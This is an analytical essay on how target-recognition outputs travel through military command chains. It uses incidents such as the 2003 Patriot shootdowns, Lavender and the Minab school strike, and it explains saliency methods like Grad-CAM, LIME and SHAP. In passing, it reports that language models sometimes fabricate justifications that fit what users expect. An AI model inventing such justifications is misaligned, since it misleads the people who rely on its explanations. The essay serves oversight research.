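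Participants searched cluttered images for a rare letter in a task that simulated reading mammograms. When the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks, the two together found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person working alone. That is slightly more than two independent inspectors should find.

In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a colleague. Cymek had scripted the marks to be highly reliable until the last block of images, when nine targets had no mark. Second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. Their second look still helped in the last block, where pairs found about six of the nine targets and people working alone found about three.

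In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for faults on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the faults it found. The robot missed five faults. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups inspected almost the whole surface of each board and took their time, so the researchers suspect that students paired with the robot paid less attention to what they were looking at. If so, a log showing that an analyst spent time on an image would not establish that the analyst checked it carefully.

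In these experiments either inspector could add a mark, so the second inspection mainly reduced misses. In an approval chain any level can refuse, which mainly reduces false alarms. The earlier example of 10,000 vehicles produced 495 false flags. If the operator, the cell and the commander's staff each independently rejected 70% of the false flags they saw, about 149 would remain after the operator's review, 45 after the cell's and 13 after the staff's. If the cell and the staff approve whatever the operator has approved, all 149 reach the commander with three endorsements. Independent reviewers would also reject some real targets, so the commander has to decide how many levels of review are worth that loss.

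*Can Simple Transmission Chains Foster Collective Intelligence in Binary-Choice Tasks?* simulated groups in which each member could keep or replace the previous person's answer. Its model assumes that most people keep an inherited answer unless they strongly disagree with it. These chains beat a majority vote only when most people were wrong and confidence was a good guide to who was right, which was rare in both datasets. If a target-recognition system reports only "tank", the next person has little to disagree with, so the label is probably more likely to be passed on unchanged than one shown with an alternative.

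### One system's output becomes another's input

An ATR label can also go straight into other software. In the earlier route-planning example, the planner chose a detour of sixteen open cells over a direct route of ten because two of those ten were within range of an enemy radar and counted for 20 points each instead of 1.

Suppose the recogniser gives the radar a well-calibrated score of 0.59, just below its threshold of 0.60. The planner receives no report of the radar, so it gives the direct route a cost of 10 and proposes it over the detour, which costs 16. If the planner had received the score, it could have weighted the cost of an exposed cell with and without a radar by the probability of each. Each exposed cell would then cost 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 20, or about 12.2. The direct route would cost about 32, and the planner would have proposed the detour. An officer who asks why the route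 runs past the radar site will find no error in the planner's arithmetic, because the threshold that removed the radar is in the recogniser, a separate program.

In August 2026 the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that modern targeting chains together several algorithms, each with its own flaws. Advisers writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) warn that as layers of analysis accumulate, it becomes almost impossible to verify the final output or trace the source of an error. This is a fair description of a chain that keeps only the final line on the map, but it may be too pessimistic for one that keeps its intermediate results, since an engineer could replay the route example in minutes.

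### What does each level need to know?

Passing every detail upwards would overwhelm the commander with data, and people at different levels have different questions. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish an explanation of a particular output from transparency about how the system works inside. They expect commanders who do not operate the system to need mainly explanations, and investigators to need both. The table applies their scheme to the crossroads example and adds a legal adviser, who has no separate role in the original scheme.

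| Person | Question | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is this label right? | The image, the features behind the label, the rival labels |
| Commander | Is this reliable enough to act on? | The probability in current conditions, the number of independent sources, the likeliest alternative |
| Legal adviser | Could this be a civilian object? | What the sensor cannot detect, and what nobody has checked |
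| Later investigator | What did each person know at the time? | The original output and explanation, the model version, the times and approvals |

Operators also have to answer their superiors' questions, and they may be less able to do so when a system has made the decision easy. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, had ten military helicopter pilots handle simulated requests from ground units to borrow their drones. Pilots took about 25 seconds to respond without help and 17 when a planning agent proposed a single solution, but with the proposal they made about a quarter more error in recalling where the drones were. Pilots who chose from a list of alternatives responded in 18 seconds and recalled the positions as well as they did without help. None of these differences was statistically significant,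 so they are only a hint that choosing helps people remember.

Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who led the US Army's work on future armoured vehicles, suggested in Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* that all information a machine gives commanders should come with a "confidence factor". That would help, but the number can stay in a report after the claim it describes has been replaced by another. The 0.62 in the opening example describes one region of one image, so it would be wrong to attach it to the conclusion that a platoon is at the crossroads.

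A legal adviser needs to know about evidence that the software could never have received. Arthur Holland Michel notes in Just Security that an infrared feed contains no information about colour. If a painted red cross is the only sign that a vehicle is an ambulance, a high score from an infrared image does not help determine whether it is one.

Preece and colleagues propose a design that packs all of these explanations into one object, and each recipient takes what they need from it. The first layer, traceability, links the answer to the internal states of the model that produced it. The second, justification, connects features of the input to the output in terms people understand. The third, assurance, relates the answer to policy and to the alternatives considered. In the marketplace example, an analyst could see which movements looked violent, while a commander could see that someone had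 considered a harmless explanation for them. The object's usefulness depends on whether the explanations in it are accurate.

### Records that travel with the answer

A provenance record lists the sensor, model and people behind a claim. For the tank at the crossroads, it could hold the image, its time and place, the model version, the scores, the threshold and what each approver looked at. The record also needs an identifier for the original detection, so the intelligence cell can recognise a second message about that detection as a copy.

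The original estimate has to be passed up the chain along with the assessments based on it. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes a small network in which one estimate reaches the same recipient by several paths. In this example, the recipient can subtract the duplicates exactly only if it also receives the original estimate directly. A commander's staff may therefore be unable to correct for the overlap between two assessments, even if they know about it.

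Each level can make this easier by passing on the information it has added instead of its final belief. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends the same for sensors where possible, because new information is closer to independent than complete estimates are. In the worked example, the operator would report a detection that is nine times as likely for a target as for a non-target. If she reported only "50%", the cell could not tell how much of that figure came from the image and how much from the 10% everyone started with.

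Summaries should also start from the original record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what six language models lost when they handed knowledge from one to the next. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and that loss disappeared when each model wrote its summary from the original record.

Having a record does not guarantee that anyone uses it correctly. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models reports with links to the earlier reports they came from. Even after ordinary training on the task, eight relays of one observation shifted the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73% or 27%. Training the same models instead with a method that also penalised such shifts made the shifts about 90% smaller.

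Investigators need more from a record than anyone else does. Tomsett and colleagues point out that investigators need either the explanation given at the time or a system that can reproduce it exactly. To test what would have happened with different data, they also need the software to respond as it did then, which may be very costly if its developers keep updating it. Probasco and colleagues recommend that units routinely log and keep data on how they use these systems.

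Investigators need to get some of their information by interviewing the people involved. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) proposes interview questions, such as at which decision points a person did and did not feel responsible. Answers from several levels of command could reveal a check that everyone had left to someone else.

### Are human subordinates any easier to question?

Commanders have always acted on reports from people whose minds they cannot inspect. Kovite (2019) argues in *I, Black Box* that critics of opaque AI overestimate how well people can explain themselves. In one experiment she describes, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They gave reasons such as liking the box, and none mentioned the word pair. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher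 sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and when they missed one, they readily explained a choice they had not made.

Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Petrov gave sensible reasons, including that five missiles were too few for a real attack and that ground radars had not confirmed them. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably influenced the decision more.

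She may be right about the cause, but Petrov's reasons were still useful. A superior could have checked whether the ground radars had detected anything, even without knowing what had moved Petrov to act. An operator who reports a tank "because I can see a turret" gives the analyst something to look for in the image, even if the operator would have agreed with the software anyway. A bare "yes" from a machine gives the analyst nothing to check. The objection therefore weakens the case for requiring a machine to reveal its inner workings more than the case for requiring it to supply evidence.

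Two soldiers who look at the same vehicle may also make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a recogniser will give the same answer to the same image. An army that installs the same software in every unit may gain consistency but lose some of the independence that makes a second opinion valuable.

Kovite hopes that explainable AI could eventually be easier to correct than human judgement. This depends on the AI avoiding the human habit of inventing reasons, but Probasco and colleagues note that language models sometimes fabricate justifications that fit what the user expects.

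### Has anyone tested a whole chain?

No published experiment appears to have followed a target recogniser's answer from operator to intelligence cell to commander. The target-recognition experiments in the previous section tested individuals using an aid. Roth and Schulte simulated the ground units' requests, so they tested only the pilots' part of the chain, and Cymek's studies involved no more than two inspectors.

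Civilian research comes closer in some respects. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which a stock-ordering algorithm advised a language model, and a person saw both recommendations before deciding. The experiment had two machines in sequence but only one person. *It happened to a friend of a friend* asked online participants to pass on a rumour and recorded whether they kept, lengthened or shortened the chain of sources. Each person passed it on once, and the researchers used a model to estimate the effect of repeated retelling.

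The arithmetic of double counting is certain, and experiments support some of the separate links, but nobody knows how often these errors compound in a working headquarters or how often a later level catches them. A military exercise could test this, because its organisers know what every vehicle is. They could plant false labels and count how many pass each level uncorrected, then repeat the exercise with the image, scores and source record attached.

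## What do wartime incidents show?

No experiment has tested a whole chain of command, so the closest evidence comes from wartime incidents. Published inquiries into these incidents can show what people at each level knew when they made their decisions. The incidents do not reveal how often such systems fail, because investigators seldom examine labels that turned out to be correct.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

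Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. Patriot assigns such labels by rule, using an object's flight profile and other characteristics. The rules covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

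The crew checked the label by sending an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. But Patriot itself used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's check had little chance of contradicting the label.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The IFF had passed a test on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery could not query the aircraft in the second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor, although an IFF unit without power might not have answered in either mode.

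Information from outside the battery might have saved the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

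The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website on military lessons, three minutes passed in all between the Tornado's classification and its destruction. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms.

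The crew broke no rule by firing. The board listed the rules of engagement as a contributory factor because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had mislabelled. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause. The Ministry of Defence published mostly practical remedies, such as an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

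In April 2003 Patriot missiles also shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot. The Washington Post (2004) reported that US Central Command found operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If the operators at all three sites were looking at tracks that the same software had labelled by the same rules, their agreement was little extra evidence that the identification was correct.

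### A vehicle at Barisha, and the record in Somalia

One night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's recognition software detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

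On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone had to judge separately, from the video or other intelligence, whether the men inside threatened the raid. Without the detection, the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed, so the software may have contributed to the deaths even though it made no error.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi does not establish what the commander saw on the screen, how long the commander had to study it, or what else suggested that the vehicle was hostile.

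Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Maven's developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

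There is no sign of a reduction, which is a fair objection to the claim that Maven made these strikes safer. The increase is harder to interpret because the number of American strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. A comparison by date may therefore mix strikes that used the software with strikes that did not.

At about that time, in March 2017, the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised civilian harm even without the software. To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would need to know which strikes used it and compare the harm per strike with and without it under the same rules.

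### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and its Lavender system rates people. Both draw on surveillance and other intelligence, so they are not target recognisers in the narrow sense. Most of what the public knows about their use in Gaza comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published his reports in November 2023 and April 2024.

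According to the April 2024 report, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred people it had marked as militants and judged about 90% of the labels correct. The army then approved the system for wide use. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, though one officer said the number kept changing because it depended on the threshold the army set.

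The officers described very short reviews. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was male. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen that person. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking for sex would have removed only the women among them, leaving the men in groups that the officers said Lavender tended to confuse with militants, such as police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old phone.

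The true error rate may have been higher. The sample reflected the threshold in use at one time, and lowering it later would probably have increased the share of wrong names. The reported rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as militants. One of Abraham's sources said that the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative".

The Israeli army disputes much of this. It has said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says that analysts must examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account of what the software does. Both accounts of the reviews could be true, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. Outsiders would need access to the software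 and its logs to settle the question.

Less is publicly known about how officers reviewed Gospel's recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that in the 2021 war the system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. The army has said that Gospel makes recommendations to a human researcher, and that the goal is a complete match between the recommendation and the researcher's own identification. That is a demanding standard for the software, but if researchers also aimed for a match, their review would no longer be an independent check.

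### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation found American forces responsible.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by the newspaper show that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. The watchtowers had gone, the school had three public entrances and a sports field, and its walls were blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command. Officers there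 used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

As far as the investigation had established by March, the wrong label was an old database entry. It was like an unexplained "yes" from a recogniser in one respect, because an officer who received only the label could not tell that it described the site as it had been more than ten years earlier.

According to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, anonymous sources differed on what planners thought the building was. One told the Post that planners had identified it as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot target in the same area.

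#### Who could have caught the error?

Several people had the chance to question the school's listing as a target. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a standing process in which staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Each entry in the DIA's target database has a number and an agency responsible for updating it. The school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff, and the volume of targets could have overwhelmed them. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March.

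Reviewers also normally recheck preplanned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to check for changes between old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. A reviewer who saw only the current image and the old label would have had little reason to ask.

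At least one analyst raised concerns about the label as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating the target, according to public reporting cited by US senator Kaine (2026) in a letter to the defence secretary. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the target database. A separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

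The platform staff use to develop targets contained alerts to verify old intelligence again. The most serious allegation, made by CNN's sources in July 2026, is that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the allegation). If the sources are right, the commanders had grounds for doubt and went ahead anyway. But the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published an account that could be used to check their claims.

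The military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA gave the military wrong targeting data based partly on outdated maps. The planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times.

#### Did any AI output play a part?

The public evidence does not show that the military used AI to identify the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to do so, the Air Force Times reported. The question was reasonable because, according to the Post's sources, Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

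But the error predated the campaign. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts, and said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets and much less for fixed sites already on its lists.

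The Air Force Times also cites an accuracy of about 60% for Maven, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures have little bearing on Minab, where the reported error was in a database, not in recognizing an object in an image.

Maven could still have played a smaller role, by ranking an old entry or putting it in front of a commander along with hundreds of others. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify faulty intelligence that it did not create, by changing the conditions under which people make military and legal judgements. That is plausible, since software that produces more targets per hour leaves less time to check each one. To show that this happened here, investigators would need to establish how the entry moved through the system and how much time each reviewer had.

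Albergotti argues, by contrast, that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system set up to search for such evidence and stop the strike. But if a surveillance tool had already detected the changes, as CNN's source said, the harder problem was getting that information to the people approving targets.

The military's own findings could resolve much of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by July, when lawmakers demanded its publication (Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). As of early July, the military had also not ordered the usual final stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One US official told Cohen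 that the independent investigation had replaced that stage, but another source said the two could have run side by side.

### Which failures could an explanation have exposed?

The table assumes that the reported facts are right, which is uncertain for every case except the Tornado.

| Case | What an explanation might have exposed | What it would have left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The very broad criteria, and the use of IFF silence in the label | A minute to decide, missing communications, rules that allowed the crew to fire |
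| Barisha | Very little, because the object was a vehicle | The judgement that the vehicle was hostile |
| Lavender | A weak reason for marking a person, such as a second-hand phone | Twenty-second reviews, acceptance of a known error rate |
| Minab | The age of the label, if the explanation included its source | Outdated data, a rush for targets, commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings |

The Tornado incident is the best case for an explanation, because an engineer could have read the rules that produced the symbol. If the screen had listed the two grounds the board mentions, the flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, the crew would have known that another unanswered query proved little, since the system had already counted the missing reply. But the same list might have made them more willing to fire, because both grounds were true and consistent with a real missile.

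The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for aircraft returning to the base, which was evidence against Patriot's label. That evidence came from outside the software's rules, so an explanation of how Patriot reached its answer could not have included it. A display that compared each track with the published return routes might have helped more.

If Lavender had given a reason such as "uses a phone once registered to a militant", an officer would have had something specific to check. Checking it would have taken more than 20 seconds, so the army would have had to approve fewer targets per day. Commanders could have ordered longer reviews without changing the software.

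At Minab, an explanation of why Maven ranked a target highly would not have helped if the ranking treated the old label as correct. The officers needed to know where the label came from, above all its date, and to see the analyst's objection. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that criticism applies whether or not software was involved. If commanders did bypass the alerts, they might also have ignored a fuller explanation on the same screen. A rule that blocked the strike until someone had compared recent satellite images with older ones would have been more likely to prevent it, if the same commanders could not waive the rule.

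## How can a target recogniser explain its answer?

Unlike Patriot, a neural target recogniser has no readable rules, so its developers have to either work out afterwards what produced an answer or build the recogniser differently from the start.

A target recogniser's explanation should be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output, not merely a plausible reason. If the screen highlights a tank's turret when the software relied on the ground behind it, the operator would be better off with no highlight.

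Stramandinoli and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which summarise how a model behaves across all its inputs, from local ones, which explain a single answer. An analyst checking one possible target needs a local explanation, while an engineer deciding whether the software is ready for use needs both kinds.

### Mapping where the evidence was

A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. One of the best-known methods for making these maps is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It was designed for convolutional neural networks, which slide many small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever a certain pattern occurs. One map might have high values along straight edges and another at round corners, although nobody chooses these patterns in advance.

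To explain the answer "tank", the software takes these steps:

1. It runs the image through the network and takes the raw score for "tank", y, before softmax turns it into a probability.
2. For each number in feature map Aᵏ, it calculates how fast y would rise if that number rose slightly. It averages these rates over the map's Z cells to get one weight for the whole map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).
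4. It stretches the grid L over the image and colours it.

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.4 for "tank". In a cell where their values are 3 and 2, the total is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the cell lights up. In a cell where their values are 1 and 2, the total is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is set to zero. The second cell contains evidence against a tank, but on the screen it looks the same as a cell with nothing relevant in it.

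An operator can recover some of this evidence by asking for a map of the rival label. For the region that scored 0.62 for tank and 0.30 for truck, comparing the maps for the two labels would show whether different parts of the vehicle supported each one.

Grad-CAM is fast, but its maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so a distant vehicle may fill only one or two of them. The map also shows only where the evidence was, so a hot spot on a turret could reflect the turret's shape, brightness or contrast with the ground.

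### Explaining a copy of the software

Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internal values, which a vendor may refuse to provide. Users can instead train a second network, called a surrogate, to imitate the first one, and then explain the surrogate's answers.

Stramandinoli and colleagues built a prototype at Raytheon using RarePlanes, a public collection of satellite images with 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft. They took a network already trained on ordinary photographs, kept most of its early layers unchanged and retrained the rest to count each aircraft's engines. They then used Grad-CAM to produce a map for each answer.

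In the better examples, the hot spots were on the wings, tail and engines, where a person would look. Other maps highlighted seemingly irrelevant features, or a patch at the edge of the image that hardly overlapped the aircraft, and some showed very little. A similar network for counting tail fins produced few hot spots, and the researchers concluded that it did not seem to be working correctly. They published selected examples, so the proportion of sensible maps is unknown.

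Some heat maps highlighted only one wing, which is hard to interpret. Aircraft are symmetrical, so two engines on one wing are good evidence for the answer "four". The network may have relied on that evidence, or it may have missed the other wing, and the map looks the same in both cases.

The Raytheon surrogate network learned from the collection's labels, which stood in for the answers of a real black box. Even a surrogate that learned from a real recogniser and matched 95% of its answers might reach them differently. For example, the recogniser might count engines by their shadows and the surrogate by their shape. A map that accurately showed how the surrogate worked would then be misleading about the recogniser.

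### Hiding parts of the image

Other methods need only the recogniser's inputs and outputs. They alter the image and record how the score changes. The best known is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced for any kind of classifier.

LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the image with random patches greyed out and runs each copy through the classifier. It then fits a simple formula, g, that predicts the classifier's score, f, from which patches are visible. The fit minimises

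Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. For the possible tank, the result might be:

score = 0.10 + 0.40 (turret patch) + 0.17 (track patch) − 0.05 (road patch)

With all the patches visible, this gives 0.62. Without the turret patch it gives 0.22, so the operator knows which part to examine.

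The formula assumes that each patch adds a fixed amount. If a turret counts only when tracks are also visible, no formula of this kind fits well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result. They also point out that some behaviour does not depend on particular patches. If a classifier calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", hiding one patch at a time will not reveal why. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the random copies are one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's results.

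*Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images* (Mandeep, Pannu and Malhi, 2020) used LIME to explain a classifier's answers on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of military vehicles from the mid-1990s. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds such images by combining echoes received from different positions. The classifier was 98.78% accurate, and LIME outlined the patches it estimated had most influenced the answers. The study did not test whether those patches had actually affected them.

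A related method, RISE, makes many copies of an image, hides random parts of each, and gives each pixel the recogniser's average score for the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, includes RISE in a scenario.

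In one scenario, a submarine officer scans the surface through a digital periscope. The software labels two vessels as civilian but cannot classify a third, which is heading towards the submarine. The officer opens one heatmap for "military" and one for "civilian". The military map highlights the front of the boat, so the officer zooms in there and recognises a whaling harpoon. The officer concludes that it is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

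This is a designed scenario, not a trial with submarine crews. The white paper does include real heatmaps for one image of a whaling ship, chosen for the purpose. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", a civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. The RISE maps indicated that the harpoon raised the military score and the rigging raised the civilian one.

The top two labels were both wrong. The low scores alone would have been reason enough for the officer to look more closely, and the map showed where to look. The officer still had to identify the harpoon, because a gun in the same place might have produced nearly the same map.

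### Dividing the credit between parts

The effect of hiding one part of an image can depend on which other parts are visible. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which handles this dependence with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a radar image is divided into the vehicle, its shadow and the background. The software covers these parts in every combination and records the score for the correct class each time.

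| Parts left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Vehicle | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Background | 3 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 6 |
| Vehicle and background | 8 |
| Shadow and background | 4 |
| All three | 10 |

Uncovering the vehicle first adds 4 points, but uncovering it last adds 6. The Shapley value is the average over all six possible orders, which gives the vehicle 5 points, the background 3.5 and the shadow 1.5. In general, the share of part i is

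φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of parts, v is the score, and the sum covers every set S of the other parts. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a broad class of additive explanations, only one way of dividing the credit has a certain set of desirable properties.

Three parts need only eight runs of the classifier, but thirty would need more than a billion, so the software estimates the shares from a sample. Even the estimate takes time. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, describe a detector of military vehicles and equipment that processes 35 aerial images a second but runs SHAP only for high-priority classes such as tanks and artillery, for uncertain scores, such as those between 0.4 and 0.6, and whenever the operator asks.

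Al-Omari and colleagues mention that detectors mistake desert shadows for trucks, an error that a SHAP map might expose. Trucks are not among their examples of high-priority classes, so with those settings a shadow that scored 0.9 for "military truck" would trigger no explanation unless the operator already had doubts. Al-Omari and colleagues did not score the quality of the explanations or test them with operators.

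All these methods also depend on what the software substitutes for the part of the image it hides. Black may be harmless in a photograph, but in a radar image it looks like a shadow, which is a clue to a vehicle's shape. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used faint random noise instead of black.

### Do the maps show what the software really used?

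Researchers often check whether a map's hot spots fall on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest hot region in each photograph and compared it with the object's true position. Their figures imply that the box was wrong in about 38% of the photographs the network had classified correctly.

The maps in that 38% may still have been faithful. If a network recognises dogs by their faces, a faithful map covers only the face, and a box around it misses most of the dog. Conversely, a map that covers a tank would be unfaithful if the classifier had relied on the mud behind it. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) offers a new kind of saliency map because existing ones cover the relevant region incompletely and lose detail, but a fuller map of the vehicle is an improvement only if the classifier used the whole vehicle.

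Comparing the maps for different labels is more informative. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested a photograph containing a cat and a dog, an older method, guided backpropagation, produced nearly identical maps for both animals, so its maps could not explain why the network had chosen one label over the other. Grad-CAM produced a different map for each animal. Its maps also closely matched the results of covering each part of the photograph in turn and recording how far the label's score fell, which is more direct evidence that the maps show what the network relied on.

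An engineer can run a similar check on any map by comparing how far the score falls when the highlighted area is hidden with how far it falls when a random area of the same size is hidden instead. If hiding the highlighted area doesn't lower the score more, the map is probably wrong. The engineer can also replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and generate the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. The Raytheon, periscope and LIME examples include no results from either check, so they show that the methods produce maps of military objects but not that those maps accurately reflect what the network used.

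### What the maps reveal about radar recognisers

Li and colleagues used the Shapley value to find out what eight neural networks relied on when they classified MSTAR vehicles. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background, as in the example above. The table gives the results for four of the networks.

| Network | Vehicle | Shadow | Background | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
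| AM-CNN | 53% | 20% | 27% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 45% | 20% | 36% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 36% | 26% | 38% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27% | 23% | 50% | 98.2% |

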